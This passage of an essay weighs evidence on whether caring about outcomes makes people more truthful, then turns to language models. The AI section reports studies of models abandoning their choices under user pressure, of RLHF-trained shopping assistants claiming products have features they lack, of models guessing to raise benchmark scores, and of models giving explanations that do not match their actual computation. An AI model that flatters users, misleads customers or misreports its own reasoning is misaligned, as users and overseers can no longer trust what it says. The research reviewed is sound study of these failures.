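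The pessimism may not have been sincere. A farmer who predicts a low price wins the accuracy bonus if the price is low and earns more from his wheat if it is high, so the prediction partly insures him against a low price. A football fan can do the same by betting against her own team. Engelmann and colleagues found some support for this explanation. The pessimism about gains was small and not statistically significant among people who described themselves as risk-seeking, who would have less reason to insure themselves. Paying someone for accuracy can make her less sincere if she also stands to gain or lose money from the outcome.

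This possibility makes Mayraz's original result more impressive, since his farmers predicted high prices despite having a reason to insure themselves. But other researchers did not reproduce that result, so it is weak evidence, and the experiments with losses are a better test of wishful thinking. Both Mayraz and Engelmann's team found that extra money for accuracy did little by itself. Engelmann and colleagues cite similar findings, including one in which offering football fans up to $50 did not correct their overoptimism about their own team. They also cite an exception, an experiment by Florian Zimmermann in which payment reduced people's bias in recalling unwelcome feedback. That fits the pattern in Camerer and Hogarth's review, because effort helps with recall.

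### Payment for political facts

People sometimes change their answers when money is involved, without changing their minds. Camerer and Hogarth describe a study in which people were asked if they would buy a juicer, a calculator or some chocolate. Thirty-one per cent said yes when the question was hypothetical, but only 9 per cent bought the product when the sale was real. Saying yes to the hypothetical question cost nothing and may have seemed polite.

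Political surveys may have a similar problem. Supporters of the two main American parties often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether unemployment rose under a particular president. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues offered some people a small reward for each correct answer. The rewards cut the gap between the parties' answers by more than half. When people could also earn a smaller amount for answering "don't know", the gap shrank by about 80 per cent.

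Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna reported a similar result for questions about the economy in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015). Paying respondents for correct answers reduced their bias towards their own party, and so did simply asking them to be accurate. The request offered no reward, so its effect suggests that some respondents already had better answers available.

Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar were less optimistic in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021). They let people consult news sources before answering, and paid some of them for accuracy. The people who were paid still tended to choose sources that suited their own side, and gaps between the parties remained in their answers. They concluded that many people sincerely held the false beliefs they reported.

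*Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)information* (2023), by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports four experiments in which 3,364 Americans judged news headlines. Paying people up to a dollar for accuracy made their judgments more accurate and reduced partisan bias by about 30 per cent. The main change was that people accepted more true headlines that suited the other party. In another condition, people had a belief stake because they earned money for picking out headlines that their political allies would like, and they became less accurate.

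### Correcting a belief or giving up a pretence

A smaller gap between the parties could mean that payment made people think harder and change their minds. Their beliefs would then be more reliable, as Caplan's account predicts when being wrong about politics starts to have personal consequences. Alternatively, people may have already known the right answer and stopped giving answers that favored their party once doing so cost them money. In that case, what they said would be more sincere, but their beliefs would be no more reliable than before.

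Payment can't completely separate these explanations. Suppose a woman who supports the opposition party enjoys saying that unemployment rose under the president, but can earn $1 for a correct answer.

- If she is 80 per cent sure that it actually fell, saying "rose" lowers her expected winnings from 80 cents to 20 cents. She will give the honest answer unless the pleasure of saying "rose" is worth more than 60 cents to her.
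- If she is only 55 per cent sure that it fell, saying "rose" lowers her expected winnings from 55 cents to 45 cents. She will keep saying it if the pleasure is worth more than 10 cents.

In the second case, she gives an answer she thinks is probably false even though she is being paid for accuracy. A gap that remains when people are paid is therefore not proof of sincere belief, especially if the payment is small and people are unsure. But payment may also encourage people to give whatever answer they expect the researchers to count as correct. Someone who thinks official statistics are faked could recite the official unemployment figure for a dollar without believing it, which would make her answer more accurate but less sincere.

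The payments for "don't know" help to show what many of these people were thinking. If they had firmly believed their answers, they would have expected to earn more by giving them than by admitting ignorance, and if they had known the correct answer, they could have claimed the full reward. Many seem to have known little either way, and to have guessed in their party's favour when a wrong answer lost them no money. They expressed more confidence than they had, which is a failure of calibration but not quite a lie.

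Peterson and Iyengar's experiment gives another reason why paying people to be accurate may not make them more reliable, even when they take the payment seriously. Someone who trusts only newspapers that favour her party will turn to those newspapers when she wants to be accurate. She will become more confident in her answer but no better informed, so incentives for accuracy help only if people can tell which evidence to trust.

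### Answering to other people

Outside a laboratory, people are rarely paid for correct answers about unemployment. More often, they have to justify what they say to a colleague, a customer or a judge, which psychologists call accountability. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that it improves judgment only under fairly narrow conditions.

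People think most carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask and is interested in how people reach their judgment rather than in a specific outcome.

Each condition removes an easier way to satisfy the audience. A junior analyst who knows that her manager wants to buy a company can please him by recommending it. If she has already recommended it in writing, she may spend her effort defending that advice. If she doesn't know what he thinks and hasn't committed herself, her safest course is to consider objections from every side. She cares equally about her career in all three situations, but it gives her a good reason to be accurate only in the last.

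Even under good conditions, accountability does not correct every error. Lerner and Tetlock report that it can reduce biases that come from too little thought, but does little for people who lack special knowledge or training. It can also make some biases worse, such as the attention to irrelevant details that Kunda described. Camerer and Hogarth found similar limits for payment.

In *Antecedents of Bullshitting* (2018), John Petrocelli studied how an audience affects bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense. In one experiment, people gave reasons why a man had withdrawn from a local election, then rated how concerned they had been with evidence. They admitted to the most bullshitting when they felt obliged to give an opinion and knew little about the man. In another, people explained their views on political issues. They bullshitted less when they expected to discuss their reasons with someone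 who disagreed than when they expected an audience that shared their views.

Petrocelli's measure relies on people to report their own bullshitting honestly, and some probably don't realise that they are doing it. The results still make it hard to treat indifference to truth as something that separates humans from machines. People who care about many things, including what others think of them, will talk without regard for evidence when they feel they ought to have an opinion and expect nobody to challenge it. Caring what others think even makes it harder to say "I don't know".

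### The best case for the caring claim

A defender of the caring claim can point out that people nearly always tried harder when more was at stake. Students in Nairobi took longer, people judging stripes concentrated more, and some people started counting dots. When extra effort could improve the answer, it often did. Small payments also stopped some people from giving political answers they had no good reason to believe. The failures came mainly from a lack of skill or clear evidence, and no sensible version of the claim implies that caring can replace skill or evidence.

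The defender can add that an hour is too short for caring to have its full effect. Camerer and Hogarth think that useful skills develop over days or years, and incentives surely matter for acquiring them. A bonus won't teach a student to interpret a medical scan during an experiment, but a doctor who worries about frightening healthy patients may learn how rare a disease is and what a positive result means. If caring mostly works this way, experiments that change a payment for an afternoon will underestimate its effect.

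These experiments also can't show what happens when people don't care at all. Camerer and Hogarth note that volunteers usually want to do well even without payment, which may be one reason extra money changes so little. The experiments therefore compare people who care with people who have an additional reason to care.

This is a reasonable defence of the modest thesis, but it makes caring's contribution indirect. Caring can lead a person to learn a method, look for evidence or check an answer, and these steps make her more accurate. However, caring doesn't reliably lead to them. In Engelmann's experiments, people wanted the prize and feared the loss, but the prize reduced wishful thinking only among some of those who counted, and someone who dreads the answer may decide not to count.

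A study in Camerer and Hogarth's review shows that caring may add little to accuracy once a good method is available. People saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which had won honours. The researchers gave them a simple formula, told them it was right 70 per cent of the time, and warned that it would be hard to beat. People who were paid nothing for accuracy mostly used the formula and were right 66 per cent of the time. People who were paid 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it for their own judgment and were right 63 per cent of the time. The difference between the two groups is small, but both would have done better if they had followed the formula every time.

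## Surveys and field records of people with much to lose

Researchers can use surveys to identify people who say they value evidence, and field records to follow people whose health or savings depend on being right. However, nobody assigned these values or stakes at random.

### People who say they value evidence

If caring about truth makes people more accurate, those who say they care should hold fewer baseless beliefs. Ståhl and van Prooijen (2017), in *Epistemic Rationality*, tested this with 343 Americans recruited online. Participants rated how important it was to them "to be skeptical about claims that are not backed up by evidence", and answered seven trick questions like the bat-and-ball problem. They also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed in astrology, a faked Moon landing and similar claims.

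Valuing evidence made a detectable difference to belief in the paranormal or in specific conspiracy theories only in combination with reasoning ability. Among people who valued evidence highly, those who did well on the trick questions rated paranormal claims about 1.4 points lower than those who did badly. The difference was about 0.3 points among people who cared less about evidence, and could have been due to chance.

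Ståhl and van Prooijen also measured how strongly people suspected that secret groups run the world. People who valued evidence were *more* suspicious, and those who valued it but did badly on the trick questions were the most suspicious. Ståhl and van Prooijen suggest that these people may be looking for the truth without the skills to find it. In a second survey of 322 people, those who both valued evidence and reasoned well again tended to believe less in the paranormal, but the result for conspiracy theories did not replicate.

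Garrett and Weeks (2017), in *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation*, found a more direct link in nationally representative American samples. They asked people whether they trusted their gut to tell them what is true and whether a hunch needs data to confirm it. In October 2016 they also asked 630 people about well-known conspiracy theories. About 46 per cent thought that an organised conspiracy had killed President Kennedy, and 15 per cent that a film studio had staged the Moon landings. People who trusted their intuition believed more of these theories, and people who wanted evidence believed fewer.

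In another survey, Garrett and Weeks measured people's demand for evidence in September 2016 and their factual beliefs in November. Those who demanded more evidence were more accurate about climate change, Muslims' attitudes to violence, Iraq's weapons and vaccines, even after the analysis allowed for politics and education. The relationship was weak, at around 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With a simple correlation of 0.2, someone above the median on one trait has about a 56 per cent chance of being above it on the other. On every topic except vaccines, people's politics predicted their accuracy better than their demand for evidence did.

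*Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality* (2023) also links a relaxed attitude to facts with a decision that has real consequences, refusing vaccination against COVID-19.

The psychologist Jonathan Baron uses the term "actively open-minded thinking" for a readiness to look for evidence against one's own view and to change one's mind. In a 2013 study by Uriel Haran, Ilana Ritov and Barbara Mellers, people could gather information before estimating uncertain quantities. Those who scored higher for open-mindedness collected more information, and this accounted for their better estimates. Persistence and a liking for hard thinking did not predict accuracy. This supports the idea that caring helps when it leads people to look for evidence, though open-minded people may have had other advantages.

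### Thinking oneself less biased than other people

Few people would tell a researcher that they don't care about evidence, but people who say they care may be poor judges of whether they follow it. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (2002), Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross described several common biases to people, who then rated themselves as less prone to them than the average American. In another of their studies, people who had rated themselves better than average read that most people overrate themselves. Most still insisted that their own ratings were accurate, and some thought they had been too modest.

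Irene Scopelliti and colleagues reported in 2015 that only one of 661 adults rated themselves as more biased than average. Most members of a group can be less biased than its average if a few are extremely biased, but this could hardly be true of almost everyone.

Pronin's explanation is that we judge other people's bias by what they do and our own by looking inward. A manager who promotes his nephew may sincerely look for favouritism in himself and find only admiration for the nephew's work. If Nisbett and Wilson are right that people can't observe the causes of their judgments, even a conscientious search would miss the bias.

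Intelligence doesn't seem to help people see their own biases. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found in 2012 that people with greater cognitive ability had blind spots at least as large as other people's. Participants who admitted to being biased were no better at avoiding the biases.

The surveys have other weaknesses. A woman who has already given up astrology may then start to describe herself as someone who needs evidence, in which case her accuracy came before her stated concern for evidence. Garrett and Weeks asked about conspiracy theories and disputed facts before asking how people decide what is true, so some participants may have adjusted their later answers to fit their earlier ones. They think this unlikely, but they accept that people sometimes endorse a false claim to show loyalty to their side, not because they believe it.

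### People at risk of Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that usually begins between the ages of 30 and 50. It damages movement, thinking and mood, has no cure, and causes death about 20 years after it starts. Someone with one affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the altered gene, and everyone who carries it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, a blood test has been able to show whether a person carries it.

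Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used records of 1,001 Americans and Canadians who knew they were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test for it when they joined the study. For up to ten years, researchers interviewed them about every nine months and examined them for early signs of the disease. The participants had enormous outcome stakes, and they also had large accuracy stakes because knowing whether they would develop the disease would help them decide when to have children and when to retire.

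Only about 7 per cent took the test during the study, and about 5 per cent took it before they had symptoms. The laboratory fee was between $200 and $300. Only 20 per cent of participants said cost was an important reason for not testing, while 60 per cent said they preferred to live with the uncertainty.

A woman who refuses the test and says "I may well have it, and I'd rather not know" can be sincere and well calibrated. But many untested people's beliefs did not match their symptoms. Those with few signs of the disease put their chance of carrying the gene at about 40 per cent on average. Those with the most signs put it at just over 50 per cent, though their actual chance was close to 100. Even when the examiner was at least 99 per cent sure that someone had the disease, 11 per cent of the untested said there was no chance that they carried the gene.

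Untested people also planned as if they were healthy. The table compares untested people and people who knew they had the gene with people who knew they did not have it. Each figure is the difference in the percentage who reported the change in the past year, adjusted for age, sex and education.

| Change in the past year | Untested, no signs | Untested, most signs | Knew they had the gene |
|---|---|---|---|
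| Retired | −0.7 | +3.2 | +5.8 |
| Divorced | +0.8 | +0.7 | +4.3 |
| Major change in finances | +0.2 | +1.2 | +15.8 |
| Change in recreation | −4.8 | +1.0 | +11.7 |

Among the untested, the only statistically significant increase was in retirement for those with the most signs. These people had at least a 90 per cent chance of carrying the gene, so if they had been planning for the likely outcome, their figures should have been close to those in the last column.

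The gas leak example suggests an innocent explanation. Someone at 90 per cent risk could sensibly carry on working if retiring too early would be at least nine times as bad for her as retiring too late. Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire, or have children, too early or too late. The answers split fairly evenly, which gives no sign that people think too early is much worse, though Oster and colleagues didn't ask how strongly they felt. The innocent explanation also doesn't explain the optimistic estimates.

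Oster and colleagues favour Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which untested people enjoy being hopeful until the harm from planning badly outweighs that enjoyment. The model fits the otherwise puzzling finding that people were more likely to take the test as their symptoms increased, even though they had less left to find out and no treatment could cure them.

### Whether the disease causes the optimism

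Huntington's disease can itself stop people from noticing their symptoms. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, argue that Oster and colleagues overlooked this. The disease damages parts of the brain involved in anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own disability. Patients overrate their own abilities but judge other people's accurately. In one study of people who knew they had the gene, half of those who developed visible symptoms didn't notice them at first.

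Klinowski and Paulsen also point out that people with the most visible signs were the most likely to report no risk at all. In the model, the downside of hope grows with the danger, so the share of people reporting no risk should never rise as the danger does. A failure of awareness that gets worse with the disease explains the pattern better.

The case for wishful thinking is weaker still among people with few signs. They estimated their risk at 40 per cent on average, which is lower than the 50 per cent they were born with, but the risk falls with every year that someone stays healthy. Oster and colleagues calculate that it is about 37 per cent for people in their early forties without symptoms, and participants joined at an average age of 42. The largest errors therefore come from the people whose brains were most likely to be affected.

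But brain damage can't explain why people who had not inherited the gene also avoided the test, or why people avoid tests for other diseases. Oster and colleagues cite a study in Malawi by Rebecca Thornton, in which 20 per cent of people did not collect their HIV test results, even though she would have paid them to. Having a great deal to lose can therefore make people less willing to find out the truth. It is less certain that having so much to lose made the people at risk of Huntington's disease believe something false.

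The study could not include people who had taken the test before it began, and they may have been more willing to face the truth. Oster and colleagues reply that very few people take the test at any age, and that participants who joined before they were 45 gave almost the same results as the rest. Volunteers for a long medical study probably also think about their risk more than most people do, which makes their inaccurate estimates more surprising.

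### Mortgage managers and their own homes

Before the financial crisis of 2008, American banks bundled home loans into securities and sold them to investors. When house prices fell, many of the securities lost most of their value. The people who traded them may have known that houses were overpriced and kept quiet, which would be a failure of sincerity. Emails that emerged in later lawsuits, in which staff called some of these securities garbage, make this plausible. The traders may instead have believed in the boom, which would be a failure of reliability.

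Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tried to find out whether such people expected a crash by looking at what they did with their own money. They picked middle managers, rather than top executives, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006 and traced their homes through public property records. A manager who expected a crash would have had good reason to sell a second home, or at least not to buy one.

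Cheng and colleagues compared the managers with analysts who studied large companies outside housebuilding and with lawyers who didn't specialise in property. The analysts worked for similar firms and probably also received large bonuses in the boom years.

Between 2004 and 2006 the managers bought second homes and moved into more expensive ones instead of selling before the crash. Their homes performed significantly worse as investments than those of either comparison group. The difference was larger in Southern California than around New York. In Los Angeles, prices rose by more than 170 per cent from 2000 to 2006, then fell by more than 40 per cent over the next five years. Managers whose firms' shares did badly in the crisis did particularly badly with their own homes.

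These results are good evidence that the typical manager was sincere about the housing market. They don't show that she was sincere about every security she sold, because she could think a particular bundle of loans was bad and still expect house prices in her street to rise. Cheng and colleagues caution that the managers were not the risky borrowers whose loans went into the worst securities. Some managers may also have protected themselves in ways that property records don't reveal, such as betting against the shares of housebuilders.

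What the managers stood to lose by being wrong doesn't explain why they did worse than the lawyers, because a lawyer who buys a house has her savings at stake too. One difference is that the managers' careers depended on the boom. They may have read the evidence in a way that favoured their side, like the participants who knew from the start that they would play the motorcyclist. But the managers chose their jobs, and people who already had faith in housing may have been more likely to go into mortgages. Cheng and colleagues also allow that even someone who weighed all the available information rationally might have missed the bubble.

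### Forecasters who soon learn whether they were right

Weather forecasters do much better than the mortgage managers. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler reported that forecasters in Chicago were very well calibrated when they gave the chance of rain.

In 1981 Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead found that doctors greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia, though doctors surely care about their patients at least as much as forecasters care about rain. Even among the patients they thought most likely to have pneumonia, most did not. The danger of missing a case would justify ordering an extra X-ray, but it would not justify overestimating the chance of pneumonia.

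Forecasters make the same kind of prediction every day and find out the next day whether they were right, while a doctor may never learn what was wrong with a patient who doesn't come back. But forecasters also have computer models and long records of past weather, so feedback may not be the whole explanation.

Forecasters who get good feedback may still not say what they think. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), the statistician Nate Silver reports that when the Weather Channel, an American television company, gave a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rained only about 5 per cent of the time. Viewers blame the forecaster when they get wet after a dry forecast, but seldom complain about carrying an umbrella on a dry day. The company knew about the bias and kept it because it cared about its audience's approval.

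Political forecasting shows how badly people can do without clear feedback. A commentator who says that a government "could well fall" can claim to have been right whatever happens. Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over many years for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). They had careers and reputations to protect, but on average they did little better than chance, and the better-known experts tended to do worse.

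Tetlock and Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for precise events with deadlines, such as a country leaving the euro by a certain date. The project paid them for taking part, whether or not their forecasts were right. Even so, the best of them, whom Tetlock calls superforecasters, were very accurate and stayed so from year to year.

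The tournament also included a randomized experiment. Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, assigned some volunteers to a short course in probability and some to work in teams. Both improved accuracy, though neither increased what volunteers were paid for it. However, the volunteers had chosen to spend their spare time forecasting, so they probably cared more about being right than most people do.

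### Real money and play money

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if something happens. If a contract pays $1 when a football team wins, a price of 65 cents implies that the team has about a 65 per cent chance of winning. Some markets use real money and others use play money, so researchers can compare the two on the same events.

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared the real-money market TradeSports with the play-money market NewsFutures during the 2003–2004 American football season and found the play-money market just as accurate. Both markets did very well against individual people. The economist Christoph Siemroth describes a contest in which almost 2,000 people gave probabilities for football games. Two extra entries that copied the prices from these markets finished sixth and eighth.

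The contest used a quadratic scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for being honest about their uncertainty. The penalty is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0.

- If she says 0.7, her penalty will be 0.09 if they win and 0.49 if they lose. On average she can expect 0.21.
- If she loyally says 1, she can expect 0.30.
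- If she cautiously says 0.5, she can expect 0.25.

Under a rule like this, even a contestant who cares only about the prize does best by saying exactly what she believes.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suggest that two effects cancelled each other out. Real money may motivate people to look for information, while play-money markets may combine it better, because players can get rich only by having been right before. In a real-money market, someone who is already rich can bet heavily on a foolish opinion. Servan-Schreiber worked for NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the answer, and he still had one when he later commented that there was "very little data" to show that real money helps (Econlib, 2017).

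In 2006 Earl Rosenbloom and William Notz compared the same two markets on a wider range of events. They found no clear difference for sport, but the real-money market was significantly more accurate on other topics. Perhaps football fans already follow the news for pleasure, while people need a reason to research a company or an election. That would fit Camerer and Hogarth's view that payment helps when extra effort can improve the answer.

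Stefan Luckner and Christof Weinhardt ran an experiment in which they varied how they paid traders in a prediction market on the 2006 football World Cup. Prizes for the highest-ranked traders produced better forecasts than payment in proportion to success. They attributed the difference to traders' dislike of risk when their own earnings were at stake. The sums were modest, though, and Econlib's article concedes that some prediction markets are too small to interest big Wall Street traders, so such comparisons can't show what very large stakes would do.

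Play money also doesn't remove all stakes, because players want to beat one another. The comparisons show that a market can be accurate when nobody risks their savings, but not that it could be accurate if nobody cared about winning.

### How much feedback explains

Rapid, clear feedback explains more of these cases than the stakes do. Weather forecasters have less to lose than people at risk of Huntington's disease, but they get hundreds of chances a year to correct themselves. Someone at risk of the disease gets one answer, perhaps after decades, and can't use it to improve her next guess.

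Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested feedback more directly in *Training for Calibration* (1980). People answered long series of general knowledge questions, said how sure they were, and then saw how their confidence compared with their results. Most became better calibrated even though their stakes had not changed, and nearly all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The skill carried over only partly to other kinds of questions.

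Feedback can also mislead. The mortgage managers could check house prices every month, and for years prices rose as the optimists had expected. This feedback was quick and clear, but it covered only the boom. A forecaster who had worked only through a long drought would have the same problem.

A defender of the caring claim can reply that feedback is useless to someone who ignores it. Tetlock's later book with Dan Gardner, *Superforecasting* (2015), gives this reply some support. It reports that a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself predicted accuracy about three times as strongly as intelligence did. But the volunteers who showed that commitment also spent more time on the questions and got more practice, and the commitment was not randomly assigned. To separate the effect of caring from that of feedback, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some forecasters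 a larger prize and others a daily score.

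## Tests of AI systems against human results

Studies of people can't show whether a speaker could be truthful without caring, because every participant cared about something. AI systems are the obvious place to look for such a speaker.

Researchers disagree about whether large language models (LLMs) lack concerns. Millière and Buckner describe researchers as sharply divided over what LLMs can do, partly because they start from different ideas of what meaning or a mental attitude is. Millière and Buckner also warn that a model's initial training to predict words does not show that predicting words is all it does. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz are more sceptical, arguing in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots produce apologies by echoing what people write and are probably not the kind of agent that can apologise.

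If AI systems care about things, an accurate AI system is not a counterexample to the claim that truthfulness requires caring. But then nobody could use that claim to show that AI systems are indifferent to truth. Evidence that they are accurate therefore matters most to someone who accepts the claim and also believes that AI systems don't care.

### Swapped preferences in people and models

Developers often pay people to compare pairs of chatbot answers, then train the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people doing this work would notice if someone swapped their choices.

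Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers. For four of the pairs, they were shown the answer they had rejected on the next page, told they had selected it, and asked to explain why it was better. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 people objected to none. One pair answered the question of why people call Lucifer the morning star. A participant chose an answer about the planet Venus, then saw the other answer, which included the claim that Lucifer is a planet, and praised it as "specific and accurate".

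Only 21 per cent of the explanations clearly drew on the swapped answer in this way. Another 34.5 per cent drew on the answer the person had chosen, as did the praise for a smile in the original card trick. Most of the rest, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either answer.

Nine participants who did not object to any swaps during the task later described the trick in a questionnaire. Wu argues that noticing a swap without reporting it makes no difference to developers, who collect only the final choice. But it matters for the parity objection, since these participants may have known their own preferences.

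Wu then had 15 language models from eight companies compare 200 pairs and give reasons. The next message to the model took one of two forms:

- **Calm misattribution.** The message treated the rejected answer as the one the model had preferred, and asked it to explain that preference.
- **Social pressure.** The message described the model's choice correctly, but stated that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider.

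Nine of the 15 models almost always corrected the calm misattribution, going along with it at most 1.5 per cent of the time. The other six went along with it 4 to 33 per cent of the time. Under social pressure, the typical model switched to the other answer 91 per cent of the time. That figure covers 13 models, because a coding error spoiled this part of the test for the other two.

Wu also tried the calm misattribution on models that had first answered with only a letter and no reasons. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 51.7 per cent of cases, compared with 1.5 per cent when its reasons were still in the conversation. Three other models did significantly worse, but six still caught nearly every misattribution. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by matching it against their earlier text, not by monitoring themselves.

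The models could consult a written record of their choice, while people saw only the swapped answer. People with such a record would probably also have caught most of the swaps, so the results do not show that the better models know their own preferences better than people do. Wu did not put people under social pressure, so there is no human figure to compare with the 91 per cent. Deferring to someone else can be sensible when two answers are about equally good, but a preference that disappears whenever a user disagrees is weak evidence of what the model had computed.

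This is a small study by a single author. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned Frankfurt's idea of indifference to truth into a number, the Bullshit Index. They calculate it as follows:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question about whether a statement is true. The probability it gives to "true" counts as its belief.
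2. They record whether the model claims that the statement is true or false in an ordinary reply.
3. They repeat this for many statements and calculate the correlation, *r*, between the beliefs and the claims.
4. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where |*r*| is the size of the correlation, ignoring whether it is positive or negative.

An invented example with four statements shows how the index treats different speakers.

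| Belief that the statement is true | Honest speaker's claim | Liar's claim | Bullshitter's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | False | True |
| 0.9 | True | False | False |
| 0.1 | False | True | True |
| 0.1 | False | True | False |
| **Bullshit Index** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

As Frankfurt thought, the liar's claims depend on what he believes, just as the honest speaker's do, so both get the same score on the index. The sign of *r* shows which of them is lying. The index is undefined for a speaker who calls every statement true, because his claims never vary.

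Liang and colleagues used the index to study what happens when developers train a model to please its users. Two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, acted as shopping assistants for customers who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G on a phone. The researchers controlled what information the assistant had about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed this product had the feature.

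| The assistant's information | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Evaluators were much more satisfied after the training, but the Bullshit Index had risen by 0.285. The multiple-choice answers suggested that the model was not much worse at assessing the products than before, but its claims to customers corresponded less closely to those answers.

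This is a problem for anyone who blames a chatbot's indifference to truth on its lack of concerns. The model presumably cared no more about phones before the training than after it, yet its claims had depended much more on its information before. The index can't exceed 1, so it must have been at most 0.715 before the training, which means the claims already depended to some extent on what the model represented as true.

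The effect resembles what happens to people who have a stake in what they believe. Petrocelli's participants bullshitted more when they expected a sympathetic audience, and training rewarded the models for pleasing their audience. But the study had no human sales staff doing the same job, so it can't show whether people would have done better. Its measure of belief is also questionable, because a multiple-choice answer is just another output. A low index shows that a model's answers agree across two settings, but not that the model has beliefs and speaks from them.

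### Rewards for guessing

A model can also produce falsehoods because its developers reward it for guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong.

Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. A model first learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this stage.

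Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but developers want high scores on standard tests, and nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. A wrong answer also scores zero, so even a guess with a 1 per cent chance of being right raises the expected score.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, compares two of the company's 2025 models on short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, almost never declined to answer, and got 24 per cent of the questions right and 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 per cent, and got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong. A test that counts only correct answers would rank o4-mini slightly higher, though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

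Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With *t* at 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model with an 80 per cent chance of being right would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), while one with a 95 per cent chance would gain half a point.

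Kalai and colleagues come close to the caring claim. Students also bluff in exams, they write, but people learn the value of admitting uncertainty from life outside school, where inventing someone's birthday soon leads to embarrassment. However, they propose changing how tests are marked, which would work on a system that can't be embarrassed. The argument has since appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Most of its authors had ties to OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the tests, but readers can check the arithmetic themselves.

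Evidence on calibration is mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be right, and suggests that training on human ratings contributes to this because raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before training on human ratings and less so afterwards.

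Good calibration in numbers also doesn't guarantee good calibration in words. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that assigns 70 per cent confidence to each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 of them right. If it presents every answer as a plain fact, its users will be misled 15 times. The forecasters in Chicago avoided this problem by telling the public the percentage.

### Explanations of their own answers

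Nisbett and Wilson could compare people's explanations only with the outside influences on their choices. With language models, researchers can also examine the calculation that produced an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the total while another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

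Like the shoppers' reasons for choosing a pair of stockings, this explanation was plausible and standard, and giving it required no access to the real process. The tracing method shows the network only approximately, but the difference between the two methods of addition is large.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), by Miles Turpin and others, reports an experiment even closer to the stockings study. The researchers gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

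Later research suggests that models may have limited access to their own processing. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the activity pattern for a particular concept into a model's network and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. According to Wu, even the best models succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. People haven't taken this test because nobody can insert a chosen thought into a human brain this way, so we can't tell from this figure whether people or models are better at introspection.

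### Motivated reasoning without a motive

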